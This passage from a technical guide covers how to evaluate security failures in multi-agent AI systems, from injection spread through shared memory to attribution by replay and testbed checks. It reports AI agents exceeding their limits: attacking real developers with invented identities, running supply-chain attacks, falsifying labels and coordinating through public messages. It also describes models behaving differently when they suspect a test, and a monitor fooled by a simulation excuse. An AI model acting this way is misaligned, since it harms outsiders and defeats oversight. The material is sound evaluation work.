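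Testing each agent alone would not provide these numbers. The mail reader can pass its own test and still repeat a false claim, as with the changed account number. A test of the payer would probably use an email that the evaluator wrote, but in the system the payer receives a tidy order from another agent. An agent tested alone also has no memory entries written by other agents.

By the same calculation, closing the memory route would reduce the total from 39% to 12.5%, while halving the pass-on rate at all three handoffs would reduce it only to 31%.

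Results should be reported for each route as well as overall. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 types of attack on a six-agent system, and four changes to the system's design cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. If the 4.2% is a simple average over the 14 types, one type could still succeed 59% of the time while the others never do.

### Testing recovery

Deleting the fraudulent email and blocking its sender does not undo what the agents have already done with its claim. By the time the company discovers the email, the mail reader has put the claim in the shared memory, the planner may have used it in a plan for next month's orders, and the payer may have exempted the supplier from delivery checks. Yang and colleagues consider recovery a key challenge for defences, and one difficulty is tracing everything that agents have derived from a bad input.

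Das and colleagues measured how well two precautions work. Across 156 pairings of scenario and model, the harmful goal reached a later agent and led it to act in 71% of runs. When another model checked each memory before the system stored it, the rate fell to 34%. Removing the memory tool reduced it to 11%. The goal still spread because the agents wrote it to ordinary files in 74% of sessions. Some goals survived 100 sessions of unrelated work. A clean-up that covers only the official memory, or a test that ends after a few uneventful sessions, can therefore miss a surviving goal.

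Cleaning agents one at a time may not work either. In Gu and colleagues' equation, the final share of carriers doesn't depend on the starting share, as long as some carriers remain. With *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.1, if a clean-up cut the share from 75% to 1%, it would return to 50% after about 17 rounds. In practice the last few carriers might recover by chance, but it is safer to stop all the agents, clean every store and then restart them. The work on contagion found that an established belief was harder to remove than to prevent, so a measure that blocks a false claim may be too weak to remove it later.

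A recovery test for the purchasing system could go as follows:

1. Save a copy of the memory, files and permissions, then introduce the false claim and run orders until it has reached the payer.
2. Delete the email and carry out the company's normal clean-up, without telling the staff where the copies are.
3. Compare what remains with the saved copy, looking for paraphrases as well as the original wording, and for any rights that agents gained in between.
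4. Restart the agents and run new orders, including orders from the affected supplier and tasks that need more permissions than the earlier ones.
5. Repeat step 4 on a copy that nobody cleaned and on one that never received the email.

The uncleaned copy shows whether the new orders could have revealed the problem. If it produces no failures either, a good result after the clean-up is little evidence that the clean-up worked. The copy without the email shows how often the same error happens anyway.

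Only orders that could trigger the failure count as evidence of recovery. If 60 such orders run without a failure and are independent, the earlier bound for clean records puts the remaining failure rate below about 5%. As with repeated attacks, the test needs one series that restores the cleaned state before each order and another that doesn't, to see whether the claim comes back.

The test should also measure how much correct information the clean-up removes. Restoring last month's backup would remove the false claim along with every genuine price change and new supplier recorded since then. If each memory entry records its source, the company can delete the entries that came from the email and keep the rest. The evaluator can check the result by counting the false entries that remain and the true ones that were deleted.

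## Showing that interaction caused a failure

Before evaluators blame a failure on interaction, they need a comparison that shows whether it would have happened anyway. The recovery test above does this for the fraudulent email by including a copy of the purchasing system that never received it. A failure in a group may be inherited, as with the forged correction described earlier. The group may also have had more tokens, tools or attempts than the single agent in the comparison.

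A group also has more chances to fail. Suppose four agents each read the same doctored document, and each has a 6% chance of obeying it. Even if the agents can't communicate, the chance that at least one obeys is

1 − 0.94^4 ≈ 22%

The agents exchanged no messages, but an evaluator who saw only the 6% and 22% figures might conclude that working together made them almost four times as vulnerable.

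### Choosing the comparison run

The right comparison depends on the role that interaction may have played.

| Possible role of interaction | Comparison run | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| None (inherited failure) | The same attack on one agent | About the same failure rate |
| Amplified | The same attack on one agent, or on the group without a link or the shared memory | The failure still occurs, but less often or with less damage |
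| Composition-induced | Each fragment or agent alone, then all together | The failure occurs only with all of them |
| Structurally multi-agent | The same group with one relation changed | The group property, such as the independence of votes, changes too |

A single agent that replaces all four purchasing agents for comparison needs their combined permissions, or it could not misdirect a payment. It should have the same model, information and number of attempts. To separate the effect of interaction from the extra chances of failure that come with having four agents, the evaluator can also test four agents that read the same document but cannot exchange messages or files. If they fail as often as the connected group, there is no sign that interaction made failure more likely.

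Removing a link avoids this problem because the number of agents stays the same, but it can break the system. If the payer loses access to the shared memory, it has no account number to compare with the order and may stop paying anyone, which would eliminate fraud but also prevent the company from buying anything.

It is often better to keep the link and change what passes through it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes four ways to edit the history an agent sees: correct an error, attribute the same words to a different source, substitute harmless text of the same length, or insert an error. In the purchasing system, the evaluator could replace the false account number with the right one, or keep it and label it as a claim from a stranger's email. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which Pakhomov and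 Nijkamp cite, moving an identical wrong claim between a model's own thoughts and messages from users, tools or memory changed the model's correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Editing the history doesn't undo its earlier effects. Suppose the planner has already put the false number in an order. If the evaluator corrects the memory entry but not the order, the payer will find a mismatch and reject the order. This test measures only how the payer responds to the entry once that order exists. To measure the email's full effect, the evaluator has to rerun the system from a point before the email arrived, leaving the email out.

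The same applies to work that agents leave for one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE* (2026), in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. A comparison like this needs runs long enough for inherited work to build up, so removing memory in a one-session test will probably understate memory's importance. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 for *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark that tests threats accumulating over several sessions, although one person classified all the papers, so the exact counts are uncertain.

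For composition-induced failures, the evaluator can follow the test of the two-part attack described earlier, and should compare the combined attack's success rate with the rate expected if the parts were unrelated. If one part works 5% of the time alone and the other 3%, at least one of two unrelated attacks would succeed about 8% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.97), so only a rate clearly above 8% is evidence that the parts work together.

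To show that a failure exists only between agents, an evaluator needs to compare runs in which the agents interact differently. Yang and colleagues give two examples. *MESA* removes or masks communication links, and *CalBench* compares different ways of coordinating while the agents hold the same private information. If two agents' votes still match after the evaluator blocks the channel between them, they may have another channel, or they may agree because they share a model or a source of evidence. Giving one of them a different model or source would test the second explanation.

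### Replaying from a saved state

The comparisons so far measure the average effect of interaction. To explain a single failure, the evaluator can restart from a saved state, as in the long simulations described earlier, but change a suspect step before letting the agents continue. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, distinguishes this kind of causal analysis from finding behaviour that merely occurs alongside failures.

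*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that does this for a single agent. It keeps everything before a chosen step and has the model redo the task from that step to the end many times. If the bad outcome becomes much rarer, it depended on something decided at that step or later. The step that does the damage is often not the one to fix. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a hidden instruction, decides to issue a refund, and issues it one step later.

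Redrawing a decision also redraws all the later ones, which can make an irrelevant step look responsible. Suppose the researcher in the purchasing system looks up a delivery time, and the planner then makes an unlikely mistake. If the evaluator restarts from the researcher's step, the planner also decides again and usually gets it right. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still clearly changes the outcome, after which the failure is more or less settled.

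This rule doesn't work well when two steps cause a failure jointly. Suppose a payment goes to the wrong account only if the mail reader omits the source of an account number and the planner fails to ask for it. Each mistake happens in 30% of redraws. Redrawing either decision while keeping the other mistake in place cuts the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so each agent seems responsible for 70 points. But redrawing both cuts the rate to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), a fall of 91 points, which is less than the 140 points the two agents seem responsible for in total.

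The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages each step's contribution over the possible orders of redrawing. Redrawing the mail reader's decision first removes 70 points, and redrawing it after the planner's removes 21 (from 30% to 9%). The mail reader's share is the average, 45.5 points, and the planner's share is the same. Shah's tool estimated shares of 44 and 45 points in an artificial case with a total of 91. He validated it only on artificial cases with known answers, and it does not handle real tools with side effects.

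To test an interaction instead of a decision, the evaluator can change the message. For instance, the evaluator could run the purchasing system 200 times from the moment before the planner reads the mail reader's summary, and another 200 times from the same moment with the false account number in the summary replaced by the correct one. The difference in bad payments is the effect of passing on the false number, starting from that state.

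*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) also changes individual steps in failed runs, and uses the successful changes as repairs. A repair that works doesn't necessarily identify the original mistake. For example, having the payer telephone every supplier would stop the fraud, even though the payer did its job correctly. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, when CausalFlow can't run the rest of a task, it predicts the outcome, which is weaker evidence than an actual run.

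All these methods assume that the restored system matches the one that failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this on 24 saved states, using a fixed program instead of a model to choose the actions. Tool calls failed at random, at a rate of 5% or 20%. Five copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% rate and 20 at the 20% rate. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. When the researchers saved that position too, all 24 matched.

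The evaluator should therefore compare a restored, unedited copy with the original run, because comparing copies with each other or comparing final scores would have missed the problem. The final scores were identical throughout. The experiment doesn't show whether such differences would change what a model does.

Models that run on a company's servers may not allow exact replay. Shah notes that they can give different answers to the same request even with the randomness setting at zero. In that case, the evaluator has to run the system many times from both the edited and the unedited state and compare the failure rates.

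### What a dependency graph can show

A long trace may contain thousands of events, such as messages, memory entries and payments. In a *dependency graph*, the nodes are events, and an arrow from one to another means that the later event used data, instructions or authority from the earlier one. Yang and colleagues recommend that the graph run from the first event an attacker influenced to a confirmed harm. For the fraudulent payment, it would run from the email to the mail reader's memory entry, and from there to the payer by two paths, one direct and one through the planner's order.

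An arrow from the memory entry to the payer shows that the payer read the entry, but not that the payer would have acted differently without it. The payer might approve any order from the planner. Also, if the entry and a message from the planner were each enough to persuade the payer, removing one at a time will change nothing, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that neither caused the failure. The graph can help the evaluator spot such cases because it shows which links to remove together. Yang and colleagues also say that a path found in a graph still needs testing by replay or by removing parts of it.

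Counting paths across many runs doesn't solve the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp classified how attacks reached agents in a published collection of 24,000 runs. Of the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% arrived in responses from online services, but 84.6% of the classified tasks (225 of 266) delivered their attack that way. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how the designers built the collection. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the data showed no clear difference between services and local files.

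### How often evaluations make the right comparison

In their September 2026 audit of 44 security evaluations, Yang and colleagues counted how many made the comparison needed to show what interaction contributed.

| Works audited | Number | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Study inherited or amplified failures | 21 | 6 compare the group with a single agent |
| Need a comparison that changes a relation between agents | 36 | 12 have one |
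| Use full traces | 20 | 1 reports an explicit dependency graph |
| All works | 44 | 42 keep the membership of the group fixed |

Some works belong to more than one of these groups. Of the 44 works, 39 compare at least two conditions, but many of these compare one attack with another, or a system with and without a defence. Such comparisons can show that a defence works, but not whether the attack needed more than one agent.

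The other works may be right about interaction, but the audit shows that their evidence can't settle the question. The audit depends on judgements about which comparison each work needed. Even on a more lenient count, which ignores whether the comparison suits the effect under study, nearly half of the works have neither a matched single-agent run nor a changed relation.

Fixed membership also limits the results, because a test in which the same four agents run from start to finish can't show what happens when an agent creates a helper that inherits its permissions, or when a supplier's agent joins halfway through. The two exceptions allowed some new agents to be created, but under one administrator.

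### Why attack success rates can't be ranked

Thirteen of the 44 works calculate an attack success rate, but they count different things. Suppose a fraudster sends 10 emails in each of 100 runs of the purchasing system. In 20 runs, one email leads to a bad payment, and three of the four agents repeat the false account number. No agent repeats it in the other 80 runs. The success rate is 20% per run, 2% per email and 15% per agent (60 of 400), and a supplier could truthfully advertise any of these.

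The number of attempts can matter even more. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a comparison of two methods for getting a model to answer harmful requests. One scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher-scoring method picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the other had only one response, so the scores don't show which method is better.

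Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to an old Llama 2 model 50 times, using a high randomness setting and no attack technique. The judge recorded at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published techniques had scored 88% on the same model, with about 50 attempts and a slightly different judge. An evaluator who wants to show that an attack technique works should first measure how often repeating the plain request succeeds.

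Judging errors can also create a difference between two equally secure systems. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks it wrongly reports as successes, then the reported rate is on average

*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*)

Suppose half of all attacks actually succeed on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it correctly labels 90% of successful attacks but also labels 30% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on it. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method.

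Rates from different benchmarks usually differ in several of these respects at once, so ranking them is little help in judging which system is safer. Yang and colleagues point out that an overall rate treats an attack blocked at the first agent the same as one that spread through several agents before it was blocked. A company choosing between two purchasing systems should run the same attacks on both, with the same budget and definition of success.

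### Whether a difference could be chance

Suppose an attack succeeds in 6 of 100 single-agent runs and 21 of 100 multi-agent runs. The difference is 15 percentage points, but another 200 runs would probably give a different figure. A *95% interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For two independent sets of runs, the standard formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for large samples, is

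(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

With *p*₁ = 0.06, *p*₂ = 0.21 and 100 runs of each, this gives 15 ± 9.2 percentage points, or about 6 to 24. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but this does not show that interaction is the cause. If a run counts as a failure whenever any of four agents obeys the attack, four unconnected agents would also fail in about 21% of runs, as calculated above.

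The formula is less reliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests and found that the formula's 95% intervals for a single rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 observations. If a system has no failures in 20 runs, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the system could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate. The choice makes little difference in the example, where an interval built from two Wilson intervals runs from 5.6 to 24.5 points.

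Testing the single agent and the group on the same attacks can make the comparison more precise, because some attacks are harder than others for any system to resist. Suppose both receive the same 100 emails, and the 6 that fool the single agent are among the 21 that fool the group. Miller's formula for paired results then narrows the interval to about 8 to 22 points without more runs.

Agents in the same run make the results less precise than they look, because they influence one another and face the same events. Suppose an evaluator runs a simulation ten times with 50 agents and records whether each agent fails. That makes 500 observations, but if one agent's failure makes others in its run more likely to fail, they contain less information than 500 independent ones. With *k* runs of *m* agents and a correlation of *ρ* between agents in the same run, the equivalent number of independent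 observations is

*km*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

For a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 500/10.8, or about 46. If 20% of the agents fail, the margin of error is about 11.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 500 independent observations. Miller found a similar effect in ordinary benchmarks, where accounting for questions about the same passage of text made the margin of error up to three times as large.

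Increasing the number of agents in each of the ten runs from 50 to 500 raises the equivalent number only from 46 to about 50. Spreading the original 500 agents over 50 runs of ten would raise it to about 179, though a group of ten may not behave like a group of 50. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the usual correction for clusters gives intervals that are too narrow when there is little data, as there is with ten runs. An evaluator who needs 50 agents in each run should therefore add more runs.

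### What a result must state

Readers can check a claim about interaction only if the evaluator reports enough detail, and basic facts are often missing. Of the 44 works in the audit, 38 reported which agents could communicate, 32 gave information about the models, and only 18 gave the exact number of agents. The table uses invented results to show what an evaluator of the purchasing system should report.

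| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One run of 50 orders, starting from the same saved memory |
| Success condition | The simulated bank sends money to an account that is not on the verified list |
| Number of runs | 100 with the false memory entry, of which 21 failed |
| Attacker budget | Up to 20 emails per run, written by a named model that knows the agents' instructions |
| Model versions | The exact version and settings of all four agents, and of any judge |
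| Comparison run | 100 runs with the same emails but a correct memory entry, of which 6 failed |
| Legitimate tasks | 96% of genuine orders completed with the false entry, 95% with the correct one |

The evaluator should report performance on legitimate tasks for both arrangements, separately from the attack results. If the system had completed only 40% of genuine orders in the comparison runs, failures might have fallen from 21 to 6 only because it paid fewer people.

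## Checking whether test results hold in deployment

An evaluator can be wrong about a deployed system because the test conditions differed from those in deployment, even after choosing the right comparison, running it often enough and reporting every detail. The same test can overstate the danger for one company and understate it for another.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that helped the models: AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody responded to alerts, and a misconfigured router let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI thinks better software around the models, bigger budgets or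 human guidance could improve the models' results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The result may therefore overstate the risk to companies with good security teams and understate it for those with neglected systems.

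### Why a result can be too high or too low

The table lists six common differences between a test and deployment, with examples from the purchasing system.

| Difference | Why the measured failure rate may be too high | Why it may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified tools | The fake bank lacks a fraud check that the real bank makes | The fake bank never times out, so the payer never sends a payment twice |
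| Safeguards switched off | The company's mail filter would have stopped the email | The filter would have held up genuine mail, and the agents would have looked for less reliable sources |
| Impossible tasks | Many test orders have no permitted solution, so the agents try forbidden ones | The evaluator removed all such orders, so the agents never get stuck |
| Fixed membership | No member of staff steps in when an order looks odd | No supplier's agent joins halfway through |
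| Invented opponents | The test fraudster knows the agents' instructions | Real fraudsters try something the evaluator did not think of |
| Evaluation awareness | The agents take risks because they assume the money is fake | The agents behave well because they assume someone is checking |

No standard factor corrects for these differences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, describes deliberately difficult tests in simulated workplaces. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. When OpenAI added the policy that tells its deployed agents when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, the same policy reduced the rate only from 6.8% to 4.3%. Testing without the policy therefore overstated the rate about fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than twofold for GPT-6 Astra.

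### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by looking for remarks about tests in the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the share was 50.6%. Astra seldom misbehaved in these tests. In one task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often mentioned being tested and Apollo had only three days.

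OpenAI tried to reduce models' awareness of being tested by building a test from real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding tool, Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the model being tested write that turn while another model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%, but those came from a mix of models, so the gap may partly reflect how much Astra writes about tests in general. OpenAI also asked a model to pick out the real conversation from a pair. The model wrongly picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

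To see whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's good behaviour, OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This is some evidence that Astra was not behaving better merely because it had noticed the test. But the method misses any awareness that a model does not write down, and OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning.

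Anthropic used the more direct method of changing the evidence to see whether the behaviour changed. During a security test that had accidentally been connected to the internet, its model Mythos 5 kept writing that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to uploading a malicious software package, and added signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the upload in every replay, and in 22% of those replays the model still looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

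Mythos 5's remarks about simulation were therefore a poor guide to what it would do if it thought the systems were real. The remarks also seem to have depended on what it was already doing. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original run, the model followed only 1% of its actions with a clear statement that the systems were real.

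Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in Anthropic's simulations only after writing that the environment was simulated. They might not have taken these actions on real systems, or they might have been making the same excuse as Mythos 5. The simulations can't show which explanation is right, because the environment really was simulated.

For the purchasing system, the evaluator could send the same fraudulent emails to two versions of the testbed, one with obviously invented suppliers and round prices, and the other with copies of last year's orders. If the agents fail much more often in one version than the other, that would suggest they respond to signs of a test. If there is no difference, the agents may be ignoring those signs, or they may have recognised both versions as tests. Removing every sign of a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent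 confined to one of its test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators.

### Tests that reached real systems

Connecting a test to real systems makes it more realistic, but the agents can then harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

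Agents acted out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI had meant to test agents separately, but later agents could access what earlier ones had left on the public internet.

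Several features of the test made such behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also acted out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

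Internet access did not remove evaluation awareness either. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent wrote that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real", but it apparently still concluded that the developers it was deceiving were part of the exercise.

Anthropic's breaches, by contrast, came from the accidental internet connection mentioned earlier. The four incidents happened across seven runs, all in exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions said there was no internet access. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with others, so these breaches are not evidence about how agents interact.

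The first review, described earlier, found only three of the four incidents because it had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents is a useful check, but four is too few to show that the search catches most incidents. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4), and the designers presumably had these four in mind when they built it.

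Safeguards would probably have stopped much of this in ordinary use. Anthropic tested its defences on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three. But a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 breach, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Evaluators who assume a monitor will catch whatever the agents do should test it on transcripts like the one from this breach.

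AISI has tightened isolation by requiring a reason for giving agents internet access instead of allowing it by default, but isolation has to hold against increasingly capable agents. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, calls relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle". She expects agents with the same motives to keep looking for holes, and wants developers to stop training models in ways that make them inclined to cheat.

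### The same behaviour in a full simulation

AISI's next test, by contrast, was fully simulated. It was based on cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. Other language models generated the response to every action the agent took, including the contents of any internet site it tried to reach. In the scenario, the agent faced a difficult security challenge, its earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident.

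According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a *supply-chain attack* (tampering with software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The two accounts may count different sets of runs, so their figures can't safely be combined.

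OpenAI's account also compares runs with and without instructions that explicitly ruled out the internet, which the live test could not have done safely. The behaviour occurred in 2 of 500 runs with those instructions and in 60 of 499 without them. Clear instructions evidently make a large difference, though they did not eliminate the behaviour.

The simulation has weaknesses that the live test did not. Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on how easily the simulated developers accept bad code, and in July a real developer refused it. The simulated user also affects the results. Astra often asked for permission before acting, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, when a person might have said no. If the planner in the purchasing system can ask a buyer to approve an unusual order, the evaluator should test the planner with a buyer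 who refuses, one who approves everything and one who never answers.

The live test showed that agents would deceive real people without being told to. It couldn't safely be repeated hundreds of times, and what one agent left behind affected later runs. The simulation could be repeated that often and allowed a comparison between models, but it can't show what Astra would do if it were certain that its targets were real, which AISI considers the main limitation. The purchasing company could start with a full simulation and then run a small live exercise with suppliers who have all agreed to take part.

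### Checking the testbed against a known incident

An evaluator can check a testbed by first seeing whether it reproduces a known incident, then varying that incident, and finally comparing the testbed's predictions with the results of a limited release. If the testbed does not reproduce the known incident, it probably lacks something that matters.

After its breaches, Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, so the simulation reproduced the behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions in roughly 30% of runs. The drop is encouraging, but the exact rates depend on details of the simulation, and Anthropic is unsure how concerned to be about the 30%.

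OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face attack. It took the hardest tasks from the same benchmark and planted a second copy of the secret in a part of the test system that agents were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered some of the attacking agents, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of this test, but warns that seeing no attacks with two planted services is limited evidence about other tasks.

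Neither test reproduces what made the Hugging Face attack a multi-agent incident. OpenAI came closer with a simulated message board that already contained instructions to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. The simulation tests how an agent responds to a board written by testers, but not whether a group of agents would create one. Testing that would require many agents with unsolvable tasks and a store they could all write to.

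A testbed should also produce few failures where few occurred. A simulation of AISI's July test in which every model attacks outsiders would reproduce the incident but miss the difference between Mythos 5 and the five models that stayed within bounds. AISI could run Mythos 5 in its later simulation and compare the result with the nine failures in 43 live runs. For that comparison, both tests would have to count the same actions. The published simulation results count completed supply-chain attacks, while the July figures count any unsanctioned action.

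A testbed doesn't have to reproduce an incident's ending every time, because the original ending may have been unlikely. In one of Anthropic's breaches, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Someone who read only the original transcript would have thought the model was much more cautious than it was.

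The company could check the purchasing testbed by replaying a fraud it has already suffered, using the same agents, permissions and memory. If the false account number never reaches the payer in 100 runs, the evaluator should look for a connection missing from the testbed before trusting its other results.

### Varying the incident

Reproducing an old failure is not enough, because developers fix the failures they know about. Before the breaches, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such exercises but thinks other gaps probably remain.

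Changing one feature at a time can show what the failure depends on. In another of the breaches, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. Anthropic replayed the attack with four versions of the evidence.

| Evidence in the replay | Runs in which the model still acted on the real target |
|---|---|
| Original | 69% |
| Added proof that the company was real | 67% |
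| Added notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Added instruction from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% |

More than 90% of the actions that remained after the notice only read pages or data. In both breaches, a model attacked real systems during an exercise. But a fix based only on Mythos 5's mistaken claims about simulation would not have helped with Opus 4.7, which needed to be told that it lacked permission, not that the company was real.

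The timing of a warning can matter as much as its wording. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. An evaluator who warns the payer about changed account numbers should therefore also test whether the warning still works after 50 ordinary orders.

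A ranking of models based on one incident can also be misleading. When Anthropic had other models take over at critical points in the old transcripts, Opus 5 always declined to continue Mythos 5's attack but almost never declined to continue the research model's. These replays covered only one turn and began with another model's actions, so they are weaker evidence than runs from the start.

The evaluator should then try variations that differ more from the original. In the purchasing system, the false claim could concern a price instead of an account number, arrive in another language, or come from a supplier's own agent that joins halfway through the order. This last version would also test what happens when the group's membership changes. Even a wide set of variations starts from something that has already happened. Help Net Security quotes AISI's view that finding failures with no precedent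 in earlier models is still "an urgent and open technical question".

### Releasing in stages

A limited release can show whether the testbed's predictions hold under real conditions. Suppose the testbed predicts that 2% of orders will send money to the wrong account. The company lets the system handle 500 real orders, and nobody reports a misdirected payment. If the company notices every failure and orders fail independently, the chance of this is

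0.98^500 ≈ 0.004%

The prediction is therefore too high for these orders. But if the company notices only one failure in ten, each order has a 0.2% chance of producing a report, and the chance of hearing nothing is

0.998^500 ≈ 37%

In that case, the lack of reports is only weak evidence against the 2% prediction. The last column of the table shows how many orders it takes before the chance of having no reports falls below 5%, if the prediction is right.

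| Share of failures noticed | Chance of no reports in 500 orders | Orders needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.004% | 149 |
| Half | 0.7% | 299 |
| One in ten | 37% | 1,497 |

Checking payments is better than waiting for complaints. If staff phone the supplier before each of the first 149 payments leaves the bank, they learn as much about the 2% prediction as they would from about 1,500 unchecked orders. If the prediction is right, those 1,500 orders would include about 30 misdirected payments, and the company would hear about only three of them.

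A prediction can also be too high because attacks were more common in the testbed than in deployment. Suppose a fraudulent email preceded 10% of the test orders and a fifth of those emails worked, giving the predicted failure rate of 2%. If only one real order in 1,000 follows such an email, the same agents would fail on 0.02% of orders. Even if the company detected every failure, it would have about a 90% chance of seeing none in 500 orders (0.9998^500). The agents would still be no better at resisting fraud than they were in the testbed.

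The company should therefore also compare the predicted and observed success rates per fraudulent email. It can send some of these emails itself during the release, using its own account numbers. If a fifth of such emails work, the chance that 30 in a row fail is about 0.1% (0.8^30).

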